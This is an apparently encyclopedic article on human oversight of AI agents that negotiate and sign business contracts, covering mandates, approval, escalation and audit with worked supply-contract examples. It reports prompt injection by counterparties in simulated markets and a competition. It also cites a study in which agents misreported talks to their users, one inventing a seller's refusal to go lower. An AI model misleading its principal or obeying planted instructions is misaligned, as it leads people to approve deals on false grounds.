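# Human oversight of AI in high-stakes business negotiation and contracting

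## AI in business deals and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of AI in business dealmaking is any arrangement that lets a person set, check, change or stop what an AI system does in a deal. For years, software in purchasing and legal departments mostly stored contracts, ran auctions and compared prices, while people made the offers. Some companies now use AI negotiating agents, which make, answer or accept offers on behalf of a person or company, called the agent's principal. By July 2026, Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecom operator Vodafone were running such agents at scale and signing binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

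AI agents appeal to companies because they save staff time. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, around a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring buyers to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in. An agent that can hold thousands of conversations at once can make these negotiations worthwhile, but it also removes the buyer who might have noticed a problem.

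### One contract from aims to performance

Take a manufacturer that buys steel brackets from a supplier for $2 million a year. The case is invented; the tools below are real.

Before anyone makes an offer, people at the manufacturer decide on quantities, delivery dates, a target price and a reservation price, which is the worst price they would accept. AI modelling can help them decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes software from Regrello, a San Francisco company, that can simulate a 15% tariff on key materials so that buyers know what price rise to expect.

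This stage matters more when an agent will do the bargaining, because the aims become its instructions. At Walmart and Maersk, buyers defined acceptable trades in advance, such as a discount in return for faster payment, then left a chatbot to negotiate with a human at the supplier. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article with data up to mid-2023, reports these cases and describes the tools of the time as deterministic. A buyer who approved the trades had therefore more or less approved every possible result. Agents built on language models do not by themselves guarantee that results will stay within the approved trades.

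Then come the offers. Pactum's *Capture savings*, a product page from the company whose agents Walmart uses, illustrates an agent that asks for a 2% year-end discount, gets an offer of 1.5% and accepts, because 1.5% lies inside the buyer's range. Other tools leave the talking to people. Lio, a purchasing start-up, sends prompts to human negotiators during a meeting. Its chief executive, Vladimir Keil, gave an example in an October 2026 interview reported by 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. A supplier claims that oil has risen 10% and asks for 10% more; the system replies that oil-based material makes up only 30% of the part, so a fair rise is about 4%. (On those figures it is 3%. A negotiator in the room would have a few seconds to notice.)

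After the parties agree on a price, AI can help draft the contract. Docusign (2026), the electronic-signature company, announced in February that customers could draft agreements and route them for review by typing requests into Cowork, a product of the AI company Anthropic. When the supplier's lawyers send back changes, an agent described in Workday's *Agentic Contract Review and Redlining Is Here* proposes edits and explains each one using the company's playbook, a written list of preferred and acceptable clauses. A contract reviewer approves the edits before the draft goes back to the supplier.

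In a large company, security, privacy, finance and legal staff each approve their own part of a contract. GC AI, which sells software to legal teams, offers to write a separate summary for each group so that the lawyer doesn't have to reread the contract for every audience. But the head of finance may then give approval after reading only the summary. If the summary leaves out a price-adjustment clause, that approval covers a clause the head of finance never saw.

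A contract becomes binding when the parties sign it, and software can take this step too. In May 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, opened an interface that lets customers' own programs accept offers on AWS Marketplace, its online store for business software. Docusign takes a more cautious approach. It marks actions such as creating an envelope, the package of documents that goes out for signing, so that the connected AI platform can ask a user to confirm them, but the mark does not guarantee that the platform will ask.

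After a contract is signed, people forget what they negotiated. *Docusign’s AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a tool that reads signed supplier agreements and flags discounts, credits and renewals that a company might miss. Docusign also plans to flag purchases that fall outside contract terms, using technology from Suplari, a spending-analysis firm. Bishop reported Suplari's acquisition in November in *A rare second exit* (2026).

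### How much the system may do alone

At any of these stages, an AI system may advise, act with a person's approval, or commit the company by itself within limits. Revilla and Saenz use a similar scale, from assisted to semi-autonomous to fully autonomous, and recommend that companies move through it step by step. Their semi-autonomous stage is less strict than requiring a person's approval, since it includes systems that accept pre-approved clauses while people keep the critical decisions.

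An agent from Drata, a compliance-software company, advises human reviewers. It checks a vendor's security documents against each requirement and quotes the exact passage behind each conclusion. A single review can involve 50 to 60 requirements. Shao (2026) described the agent in November in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*. Quoting the passages is a good design because the reviewer can check a conclusion in seconds, but it does not help the reviewer find passages the agent overlooked.

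AWS Marketplace has a checkout assistant that takes a buyer through pricing, configuration and purchase in conversation, "with a human confirmation", an AWS vice president told Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*, on 30 November. Maersk has used the same arrangement in negotiation, where its AI system bargains with the supplier and a human expert approves the final agreement.

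In the same month, AWS introduced agents that can commit a company to a purchase. A customer gives an agent a budget for certain products and sets rules for which purchases need a person; the rest go through without one. Haranas adds that the agents can buy only select products and that the charges pass through the billing and budget controls the customer's finance team already uses. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs the marketplace, told Shao that a customer could require a human handoff on everything, or let agents buy some categories "100% independently". He gave speed as the reason. His example was an agent that picks a login service for a website, starts a free trial and perhaps pays for a month, which is a small purchase that can easily be cancelled. A year earlier, AWS (2025) had announced a marketplace assistant that compared products and wrote purchasing proposals for people to act on.

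Walmart's agents do more actual bargaining. According to Revilla and Saenz, they settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. Procurement Magazine (July 2026) described Pactum's agents handling payment terms and price discounts for the retailer. ASCM, a supply-chain association, reports deals with 68% of participating suppliers and average savings of 3%, while MIT Sloan Management Review reports savings of 7% to 10%.

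Even the sellers of these systems expect humans to stay involved in the largest deals. An executive at Vanta, another compliance company, told Shao that deals of seven figures and up will always have a human involved. According to an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgment. But the size of the deals that customers leave to an agent can grow over time. Keil said that Lio's customers began by confirming every round of a negotiation, then let the agent bargain alone over thousands of dollars, and later over tens and even hundreds of thousands. Human specialists stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, and most of the disagreement concerns the deals in between.

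### Forms of oversight and what they can stop

A company can oversee an AI system before negotiations, during them, just before signing, or afterwards. The timing largely determines what each form of oversight can prevent.

A **mandate** is the set of limits on price, terms and topics within which an agent may commit its principal. A mandate for buying the brackets might allow any price up to $10.40 apiece and payment between 30 and 75 days after invoice, and forbid exclusivity. If the software enforces these limits, the agent cannot exceed them on any deal, however many it negotiates at once. But a mandate does not prevent a poor bargain within the limits or a term that nobody thought to limit. It also offers no protection of its own after the contract is signed. The law determines whether a company can disown a deal that its agent made outside the mandate.

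**Prior approval** means that a person must accept an offer, clause or contract before it binds the company. The approver sees the actual deal and can still refuse it. However, approval catches only the problems that person notices, and it gives no control after the contract is signed. It can also come too late even before signature. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, observes that approval prompts can fail because they are too frequent, too technical, or timed after the meaningful decision. Suppose the agent conceded a steel-linked price in the second round of talks. A manager who first sees the contract in the sixth round can refuse it, but only by reopening a bargain that the supplier thought was closed.

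**Escalation** passes a decision from the AI system to a person when a set condition is met. It often works together with a mandate. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope" inside which the system acts; at the boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate or abstain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the trigger as a rule:

escalate if *p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*

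Here *p* is the estimated probability of success, *τ* is the lowest acceptable confidence, and *B* is the amount the agent may spend alone. The same guide counts purchases among irreversible actions. Read literally, this means every purchase goes to a person, so the spending limit is redundant and escalation becomes prior approval. AWS and Walmart evidently use looser triggers, based on money and product category. The confidence test also fails when an agent is confident but wrong, because it does not trigger escalation. Once the agent has signed, a person can no longer intervene.

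**Audit** means examining deals after they are made. Pactum records every offer, counteroffer and decision for this purpose. An audit comes too late to keep a contract from binding, and correcting a mistake usually requires the supplier's consent, a right to terminate, or a legal claim. But an auditor who finds a faulty payment term after forty deals can keep it out of the next two thousand. This matters more with agents than with human buyers because, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, automation scales systematic errors across transactions as well as gains.

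### What makes an agreement high-stakes

An agreement is high-stakes if its failure would cause a party a large loss, if it is unusual or hard to undo, or if it carries heavy liability, meaning the company could owe others a lot if something goes wrong. Agreements often have some of these properties but not others. One example is the non-disclosure agreement, in which a company promises to keep another's information secret. Revilla and Saenz report that the chip maker Advanced Micro Devices uses an AI tool from the legal-software firm Luminance to mark up such agreements autonomously. This makes sense because companies sign near-identical ones all the time, no money changes hands, and most of the information they cover would do little damage if it leaked. A typical one is therefore neither unusual nor likely to cause a large loss. But a leak can't be undone, and if the agreement has no cap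 on damages, the liability could be very large.

A spending limit would not stop that agreement, because its price is zero. Budgets and seven-figure thresholds measure what a company pays, which roughly indicates how much it could lose but reveals little about whether the deal can be reversed, how novel it is, or what liability it creates.

### The errors that oversight has to catch

How much oversight a deal needs depends on how often errors occur, how much they cost, and what share of them a reviewer catches in time (the detection rate). Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, takes these three measures from risk analysis and applies them to AI in court filings. He found studies of how often particular tools fail, but none that graded the severity of failures or measured how easily people detect them. The three measures have to be considered together, since a company can tolerate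 a misspelling in every contract, but a liability cap missing from one contract in a thousand might cost more than the automation saved.

Detection depends heavily on the kind of error. Here is a clause from the bracket contract:

> **7.2 Price adjustment.** On 1 January each year, the price of the Goods changes by the same percentage as the steel index named in Schedule 4.

Suppose that Schedule 4 lists delivery addresses and the index is in Schedule 3. The wrong reference is an error of commission, something wrong that appears in the text. A reviewer can find it by turning to Schedule 4. Suppose the parties had also agreed to cap any increase at 5% a year. Clause 7.2 has no cap, which is an error of omission, something needed that is missing. A reviewer could correct the schedule number, reread the clause and find nothing else wrong with it. If steel then rose 20%, the manufacturer would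 pay $2.4 million for a year's brackets instead of $2.1 million.

Williams argues that reviewing the output can never be enough, because the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This seems too strong for contracts, since a checklist of standard protections or a comparison with the terms the parties agreed would expose the missing ceiling. But a checklist covers only the omissions that somebody foresaw, and a promise specific to one deal may exist only in the negotiators' memories or, if an agent did the bargaining, in a log that someone has to read.

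There are three positions on where a person must still decide. Some hold that a person should approve every high-stakes agreement before it becomes binding, because a mistake may be impossible to undo afterwards. Others think a company has enough control if it sets limits in advance and escalates the exceptions, without approving each deal. Still others doubt that human review deserves the trust placed in it, since a reviewer who misses most of the errors adds very little safety.

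## The case for human approval of every high-risk agreement

Most people who want a human to approve every high-stakes agreement are happy to use AI for the rest of the work. ACC Docket's *AI-Augmented Contract Negotiation*, a guide for in-house lawyers, recommends AI tools for marking up non-disclosure agreements and comparing vendors' clauses with a playbook. It likens the tools to a junior associate and adds that "you wouldn't let AI negotiate your most important deals unsupervised."

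Professional bodies and regulators take a similar position. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers must not let an AI agent act "in a representative capacity" without meaningful supervision and review. The guidance applies to lawyers, not to a purchasing manager who deploys an agent. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, wants companies to define checkpoints where a person must approve "high-stakes or irreversible actions."

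Some AI developers also support human approval of high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* says humans should keep control "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made." The company later let agents trade the belongings of 69 employees with no human sign-off, but a footnote in its account of the experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), says this is not how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a study of AI agents in a simulated market, concludes that agents should assist human decision-making, not replace it. Both companies sell AI agents, so this caution goes against their commercial interest, although it also leaves responsibility with the customer.

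A contract requires mutual assent, meaning that both parties agree to its terms. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, a student article in the Southern California Law Review, Snell (2026) argues that when AI handles a contract from start to finish, no human has agreed to anything. She considers this flaw plainest in deals that are worth millions or billions or that change a company's structure. But she accepts that people who sign a contract they don't understand have arguably still assented to it. Her argument therefore supports requiring a human signature, which a manager can give without reading the contract. The case for careful approval depends on five other arguments.

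### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An agent works from its instructions, and people leave things out of instructions. ACC Docket gives the example of an AI tool that recommends the most protective clause available without knowing that the other side is the company's largest customer.

Suppose the supplier's engineers in the bracket negotiation are helping the manufacturer design a lighter part, and nobody tells the agent. The agent threatens to move the order elsewhere and wins a 3% discount, worth $60,000 a year. The supplier then reassigns its engineers to a customer it trusts more.

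Something similar happened in Project Deal, at lower cost. Anthropic had its model Claude interview each employee for less than ten minutes, and one employee's agent then bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. He could have refused the purchase at a glance, but few people would think to list what they already own when asked for instructions. This is a good argument for approval at signature, because people often recognise a bad deal they could not have described in advance.

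Having a manager approve the contract at signing would not have saved the engineering partnership, though. The manager would have seen a 3% discount and no mention of the threat. Someone who knew about the partnership needed to be involved before the agent started bargaining.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) supports involving people earlier. The experiment ran 11,200 negotiations across seven bargaining games and eight AI models. In some runs, the agent had its user's preferences in writing and bargained alone. In others, it had to learn them from a user, played by another AI model, whose consent it needed to close a deal. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents that bargained alone. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part in the opening conversation and then left the rest to the agent. There was no gain when the user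 answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you."

Unwritten knowledge cannot explain these gains, because the written instructions already contained the user's preferences. The researchers do not fully know what caused them. The benefit also disappeared in two games where players divided several kinds of goods, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to contracts, since they usually involve trades across many terms.

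Pan and colleagues also found that in about 13% of runs, the user's own agent misreported the talks or left out an important alternative. The users could not see the messages between the two agents. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. Someone who relies on the agent's summary when approving a deal at signature may therefore consent on false grounds. To check the summary, the approver needs the record of the talks.

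### Clauses that are harmful together

Clauses in a complex contract can change each other's effects. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on agreements that software enforces on AI agents, gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could comply with every clause and still book a useless trip.

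The bracket contract could contain a more expensive version of this problem. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose an agent negotiates these three clauses:

> **9.1 Indemnity.** The Supplier will reimburse the Buyer for all sums the Buyer must pay to third parties because of defective Goods.
>
> **10.1 Liability cap.** The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement will not exceed the price the Buyer paid in the previous 12 months.
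>
> **11.1 Insurance.** The Supplier will carry product liability insurance of at least $10 million.

Each clause looks acceptable on its own. The indemnity provides full reimbursement, a cap of one year's spending is a common commercial term, and $10 million of insurance seems generous for a $2 million contract.

Then a bracket fails, people are hurt, and the manufacturer has to pay them $8 million. Clause 9.1 requires the supplier to reimburse the full amount, but clause 10.1 caps the supplier's total liability under the agreement, including the indemnity, at $2 million. The supplier's liability insurance doesn't cover the rest, because it pays only what the supplier owes. Unless the manufacturer has a claim outside the contract, it loses the other $6 million.

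The parties could fix this by excluding the indemnity from the cap. The supplier would then owe $8 million, which is within the insurance limit. Someone should still check whether the policy excludes liabilities that the supplier took on only by contract. If it does, the manufacturer would have an $8 million claim against a company that may be unable to pay it.

This argument supports approval at signature, since the clauses aren't final until then, but the same person has to read all three. If the legal department approves the indemnity, finance approves the cap and the risk manager approves the insurance, nobody has seen the gap. A mandate would also work here, because commercial lawyers know to ask whether a cap covers the indemnity, so a company can prohibit caps that do. But a company can't write such a rule for a combination it has never thought of.

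### A counterparty that looks for weaknesses

A supplier profits from anything that makes the buyer's agent concede. If a phrase works on an agent, the supplier can use it in every negotiation with that agent, whereas a bluff that works on one human buyer may fail on the next. Anthropic warned in its account of Project Deal that agents trading among corporations might face very different incentives from agents trading among colleagues. One danger it named was prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company describes several layers of defence against such attacks and says that even together they are no guarantee.

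Microsoft tested older models, including GPT-4o, in a simulated market where some sellers used fake credentials, invented reviews or planted instructions. Three of the models sent every payment to the manipulative sellers when faced with planted instructions, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

Much of this argument favours mandatory approval. If software outside the model enforces the $10.40 ceiling, the supplier can't persuade the agent to exceed it. Human approval adds a reader who will not obey instructions meant for a machine and who may notice an odd exclusivity clause. Approval is much less useful for catching a mediocre price. An approver who sees $10.30 can't tell that a firmer negotiator would have got $9.90. In Project Deal, people with a weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did.

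### Choosing how much risk to carry

Suppose the supplier offers to exclude the indemnity from the cap if the manufacturer pays 3% more, or $60,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of an $8 million claim, the expected saving is

1% × $6 million = $60,000

The two offers cost the same on average, so the calculation doesn't determine which one to accept. A company with plenty of cash might reasonably keep the lower price, but one that would go bankrupt after losing $6 million should probably pay for the protection.

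Supporters of approval say that the decision to accept a high-risk agreement belongs to the people who answer for the company. ACC Docket recommends human review partly to catch mistakes and partly to "maintain accountability." A National Law Review article says that in legal work, "a human lawyer answers for the work," whatever the technology does. Snell adds that it is unclear whether the user, the developer or anyone else should be liable if an AI agent's contract harms someone. She finds no precedent for holding the software itself responsible.

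I find no flaw in the principle, but it matters who approves. A contract reviewer who clicks "accept" has no more authority to stake $6 million than the agent does. The principle also does not require a decision on each deal. If the directors rule that the company may never carry more than $1 million of uncovered product liability, they have made the choice and the agent only applies it. Such a mandate is enough for risks the company has already considered, but for a new kind of risk, someone with authority has to decide before the company signs, preferably while the supplier's other offer is still open.

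### Someone who can give their word

Contracts leave out much of what the parties rely on. A supplier might keep spare capacity for a manufacturer because the manufacturer's head of purchasing promised to call before looking elsewhere. The supplier believes her because she would be embarrassed to break the promise and would have to face the supplier again next year. An AI agent could write the same promise, but nobody's reputation would depend on keeping it.

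Little evidence supports this argument. Snell makes a similar point when she writes that clients in mergers, partnerships and some property deals are likely to value an attorney's human touch, but she offers no data and is discussing a lawyer's own client, not the other party. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs, but the median item cost $12 and the sellers were colleagues, so the trades required little trust.

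If the argument is right, it supports involving the executive during the talks. An executive who first saw the contract on the morning of the signing can sign it, but the supplier has little reason to rely on that executive's word about anything the contract leaves out.

### The cost in time

Critics object that approval removes the gain in speed. An agent is much less useful if each of its negotiations has to wait for a manager's approval.

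Reviewing only high-stakes agreements takes a modest amount of staff time. Suppose a company's agents negotiate 2,000 agreements a year, of which 40 are high-stakes, and a proper review takes three hours. Reviewing the 40 would take 120 hours a year, compared with 6,000 hours for all 2,000, which is full-time work for about three people. Walmart's agents save money mainly on routine terms, which supporters of human approval can leave to the agents.

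Some supporters ask for more than this. ACC Docket suggests that a company might require human review of every AI-generated edit, "no exceptions," which would use up much of the time AI saves. It could also make the reviews worse. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, so its programming tool, Claude Code, can let them approve an overall plan instead of each step. In a negotiation, a manager could approve the strategy at the start and the contract at the end, and leave the rounds in between to the agent.

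A company can also write an approval requirement into the agent's mandate. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on people's behalf, defines an "ask me first" band of possible deals. An agent that closes a deal inside the band without prior approval has exceeded its authority, even if the terms are good. For the brackets, the agent might accept any price up to $10.00 on its own, ask about prices between $10.00 and $10.40, and refuse anything higher.

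Like spending limits, price bands miss agreements that are dangerous for reasons other than price. ACC Docket suggests a list of clauses that always go to an attorney, such as caps on indemnities, intellectual property warranties and changes to the governing law. This would catch a free non-disclosure agreement with unlimited liability, but also the many ordinary supply contracts that contain such clauses. The objection about speed is therefore fairly strong for a company that can't tell which of its agreements are high-stakes, and weak otherwise.

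### What a better agent would change

A second objection is that these arguments rest on weaknesses that better models won't have. Parts of the published case are indeed out of date. In 2025 the consulting firm KPMG argued for human oversight partly because language models struggled with long contracts. Snell says that AI struggles with customization, context and complexity, but her experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model. She asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly it would advise different clients to renegotiate 30 lease clauses. Its ratings averaged three to four points higher for corporations and nonprofits than for individuals, which she reads as possible discrimination. This result is weak evidence about current agents, and an approver looking at a single lease could not have detected the difference anyway.

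Models also differ greatly. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported the talks to its user in 46% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.3%.

A highly capable agent would read the indemnity, the cap and the insurance clause together, probably more patiently than a tired manager. The value of human review then depends on how often the agent still makes mistakes. Suppose it leaves the same gap in one contract in ten, each contract runs for a year, and the chance of an $8 million claim in that year is 1%. A gap costs $60,000 on average, so the expected loss is $6,000 per contract. A three-hour review that costs $1,200 pays for itself if the reviewer would find at least 20% of such gaps. If the agent leaves the gap in only one contract in 100, the expected loss falls to $600. Review would then cost more than it saves even if the reviewer caught every gap, so the risk from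 interacting clauses would no longer justify it.

The argument about exploitation gets weaker but does not disappear, because suppliers will have better agents too. A human approver probably could not outwit an agent that had just outwitted the manufacturer's agent, but enforced limits would still help.

Unwritten knowledge becomes a smaller problem, because a capable agent with access to the company's email might find out about the engineering partnership, or think to ask. Anthropic reports that Claude already checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, but also notes that "only the user can settle" some questions of preference or intent. A manager may not know how much the partnership is worth until the supplier puts a price on it. A better agent would recognise such a question and bring it to the manager, who would still decide.

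The argument about risk holds even if the agent makes no mistakes. The two offers on the indemnity cost the same on average however well the agent calculates, and someone still has to choose between them. The argument about giving one's word holds as long as counterparties care who stands behind a promise, and they may care less once they bargain through agents themselves.

None of the surviving arguments strictly requires a person to read the finished contract. A company could decide in advance how much risk to accept, and its managers could make their promises during the talks. The case for approving every high-stakes agreement at signature therefore depends on how much a company can decide beforehand. Supporters can reply that many agreements are high-stakes because they are unusual, and nobody can set sensible limits for a deal they haven't imagined.

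## The case for limits set in advance

Companies that automate small purchases usually want a person to set limits in advance and then see only the deals that fall outside them. Some designers of systems for delegating work to AI agree for routine tasks, but keep human approval for dangerous ones. The companies' case starts from the fact that many small purchases would not be negotiated at all without an agent.

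### Deals that no buyer had time for

Walmart first tried its chatbot on supplies it does not sell to shoppers, such as shopping carts and fleet services. It invited around 100 suppliers and 89 took part. ProcureCon Supply Chain, an industry conference that quotes Harvard Business Review's account of the pilot, reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. It also got more time to pay, although accounts differ on whether suppliers agreed to wait 35 days longer or 35 days in total. Walmart later extended the tool to transport rates and some goods for resale.

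A saving of 1.5% on a $50,000 contract is $750. Pactum charged $600 to $6,500 per successful negotiation, according to Fortune (2021). Even the lowest fee would leave only $150, plus whatever the later payment date is worth. If a manager then spent three hours reviewing the contract, at the $1,200 assumed earlier, the company would have done better not to negotiate.

Pactum advertises bigger numbers, saying that the industrial company Honeywell has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%, with 80% of suppliers engaging. These figures come from a vendor describing a customer it chose to publicise. In a teaching case on Walmart and Maersk, Thunderbird, a business school at Arizona State University, also found savings but described difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that suppliers without a current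 contract often suspect that buyers use automated negotiations only to push down the prices of those who have one.

These results all measure money saved, deals closed or suppliers' reactions, not the harmful terms that agents accepted. They are good evidence that agents with limits are worth using for small, repetitive contracts, but they provide little evidence about whether the limits would prevent an expensive mistake in a large one.

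### What goes into a mandate

When a company set up Pactum's software in 2021, human negotiation experts first asked what it wanted on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, Fortune reported. They also asked which of these it would trade against each other and which limits it could not cross. Pactum now tells customers that they set "the ask and the limits once" and its agents then negotiate with every supplier in scope.

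For the steel brackets, the answers might produce this mandate:

| Part of the mandate | Setting |
|---|---|
| Target price | $9.80 apiece |
| Reservation price | $10.40 apiece |
| Terms the agent may trade | Payment 30 to 75 days after invoice; 180,000 to 220,000 brackets a year |
| Forbidden term | A liability cap that covers the supplier's indemnity |
| Spending ceiling | $2.3 million a year |
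| Escalation | The supplier insists on more than $10.40, or three rounds pass without progress |

The agent also needs a value for each term it can trade. If the manufacturer borrows at 6% a year, paying for a $10 bracket 30 days sooner costs it about 5 cents, so the agent should offer faster payment only in return for a larger price cut. Before an offer goes out, software compares it with the mandate and sends anything outside the limits to a person. The system logs every offer, and an auditor later reviews a sample of deals and tightens or loosens the limits for future ones.

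How wide the limits should be depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. In high-stakes work, an agent would get permission only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. Agents that have not yet earned trust would face caps on the value of each transaction. The proposal therefore supports using limits for routine deals, but many of the most important agreements would still need prior approval.

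The proposal has not been tested in an experiment, but it includes a useful warning about widening an agent's limits as its record improves. An agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A thousand successful $5,000 purchases are therefore weak evidence that the agent can handle a $5 million purchase, where the supplier has lawyers and more to gain from a hidden clause.

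### Keeping talk separate from commitment

An agent can be free to discuss a deal without having the power to close it. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) describes a design for business negotiations that is based on this separation. In it, an AI delegate talks to the counterparty on behalf of a human principal.

The delegate starts by gathering facts, and it may not bargain until it knows enough of them. The design measures this as

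completeness = required facts known ÷ all required facts

Suppose a purchase has six required facts, including the specification, the delivery date and the warranty. If the delegate knows four of them, its score is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the threshold is 0.7, it must ask at least one more question before it mentions a price.

Once bargaining begins, software checks each of the delegate's messages before it is sent. If a draft contains binding language, the software rewrites it in tentative words and requests a person's approval. The delegate may write that the company is "exploring options", but it may not commit to ordering 500 units by Friday. The software also requests approval if a draft goes beyond the limits.

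When the delegate escalates, it pauses the talks and sends the principal a summary, the limit at risk and a set of options. In one of Zhao and Li's examples, a job candidate asks for $105,000 and the approved range ends at $100,000. The hiring manager can hold at $100,000 and risk losing the candidate, seek a bigger budget, or keep searching, which would delay the hire by two to four weeks. A manager can answer this in a minute because the software has already framed the decision, but the manager also depends on that framing being fair.

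GAIA saves time on the conversation, but a person must approve every binding sentence. A company that wants its agents to close deals, as Walmart's do, would have to let them send binding language without approval whenever the terms fall within their mandate.

The check on wording is also unreliable. Zhao and Li acknowledge that software trained to spot commitments may miss paraphrases. "Please send the first 500 by Friday" contains no obvious promise, but a supplier could reasonably treat it as an order. A stronger separation would deny the agent access to the system that issues purchase orders, although the law may still treat the agent's messages as binding.

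The design can also give away the principal's position. Zhao and Li suggest that a delegate near its limit should tell a supplier who wants $65,000 that the approved range is $50,000 to $60,000. After reading that, the supplier has no reason to accept $55,000. Agents can also reveal their positions involuntarily. PYMNTS describes a competition run by MIT researchers in which one entrant used prompt injection to trick opposing agents into disclosing theirs. Keeping the reservation price in the checking software, where the model can't read it, would prevent that, but a supplier could still find the limit by raising the price a few cents at a time until the agent pauses to consult someone.

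Zhao and Li call their work theory-first and leave large-scale testing for future work, so nobody yet knows how often the checks would fail or how many escalations they would produce.

### Approving the plan

A person can also approve the agent's plan before the talks start. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can similarly edit and approve a plan before the agent carries it out, and can still interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic finds that users tend to care more about judging the overall strategy than the individual steps.

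A plan for the brackets might have the agent open at $9.40, offer faster payment before more volume, and threaten to move the order if the supplier won't go below $10.20. A manager who knows about the supplier's engineering help would strike out the threat.

A plan's weakness is that it describes only one side's moves. According to Anthropic, agents often meet situations their plan did not cover. A negotiating agent will meet them constantly because the supplier has a plan too. The manager's approval is also only an instruction to the agent unless software enforces it, and software that checks prices would not detect a threat.

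### An offer the mandate did not foresee

The mandate in the table leaves out the ban on exclusivity that an earlier version contained, as a buyer in a hurry might. It also has no rule on renewal. Suppose the agent has reached $10.00 apiece for 200,000 brackets, with payment after 60 days, on a one-year contract. The supplier then offers $9.60 if the manufacturer accepts two clauses:

> **3.4 Supply.** For three years, the Buyer will purchase all of its requirements of the Goods from the Supplier.
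>
> **12.2 Term.** This Agreement continues for further periods of three years unless a party gives notice at least 180 days before the current period ends.

The first clause makes the supplier exclusive and the second renews the contract automatically, though neither uses those words.

If the software treats anything the mandate doesn't mention as permitted, the offer passes every check. The price is below the target, the payment date and volume are in range, and the yearly cost of $1.92 million is below the ceiling. The agent accepts, and the log records a saving of $80,000 a year.

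A year later, another supplier offers the same bracket for $8.60. The manufacturer can't switch, so it overpays by $200,000 a year for two years. Minus the $80,000 it saved in the first year, its loss is $320,000. If nobody remembers to give notice, the contract renews for three more years and the loss reaches $920,000.

This kind of loss results partly from the incentives on both sides. An agent instructed to lower the price will trade away whatever its mandate lets it concede without penalty, and the supplier has a strong incentive to move its profit into terms the agent doesn't value. The most expensive mistakes are therefore likely to involve terms that the limits don't cover.

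The manufacturer could instead require escalation for any term the mandate doesn't cover. The agent would pause and send the two clauses to a manager, who might refuse them or offer one year of exclusivity without renewal for $9.80. The manager might also accept the offer unchanged, because the manufacturer would give up little by agreeing to exclusivity if no other supplier could pass its quality tests within three years.

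A third rule is to have the agent refuse unfamiliar terms. This takes no staff time, but the agent will reject good offers along with bad ones.

A spending ceiling that covered the total commitment would also have stopped the offer, even if nobody had thought about exclusivity, because three years at $1.92 million a year comes to $5.76 million. Limits on consequences, such as total spending, contract length and potential liability, cover more surprises than a list of banned clauses.

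### Can people write complete limits?

People can't list every harmful term in advance, but the rule that sends unfamiliar terms to a person works with an incomplete list. The burden it creates depends on how often it triggers. If the supplier insists on its own standard contract, with thirty clauses that the mandate doesn't mention, every deal goes to a manager, just as it would under prior approval.

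Walmart's pilot avoided this with structured scripts that guided suppliers through the negotiation. A retailer of Walmart's size can ask a small supplier of shopping carts to answer the retailer's questions in the retailer's format, but a manufacturer that spends $2 million on brackets may have to work from a contract that the supplier's lawyers have marked up. Limits are therefore easiest to write when the buyer controls the form of the agreement, and in high-stakes agreements the buyer often doesn't have that control.

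Even a complete list of terms can contain the wrong numbers. Suppose steel makes up 40% of the cost of a bracket and its price falls by 20%. A fair price for a $10 bracket drops by about 80 cents, but the agent is still allowed to pay up to $10.40. Fixed limits go out of date fastest for products with volatile prices, and Revilla and Saenz report that Henkel, a maker of consumer goods and adhesives, has used AI negotiation for such products. The bracket buyer could tie its limit to a steel index or make it expire after a month.

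Limits on single deals can also fail to control the combined effect of hundreds of deals. If an agent agrees to pay 300 suppliers 30 days sooner in return for a discount, and each contract is worth $50,000, $15 million leaves the company a month early. Each deal is within its limits, but the company may run short of cash. Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing permission rules as code, so that a company can check their combined effect before it switches the agents on. A simpler protection is a second limit that applies to all the agents together.

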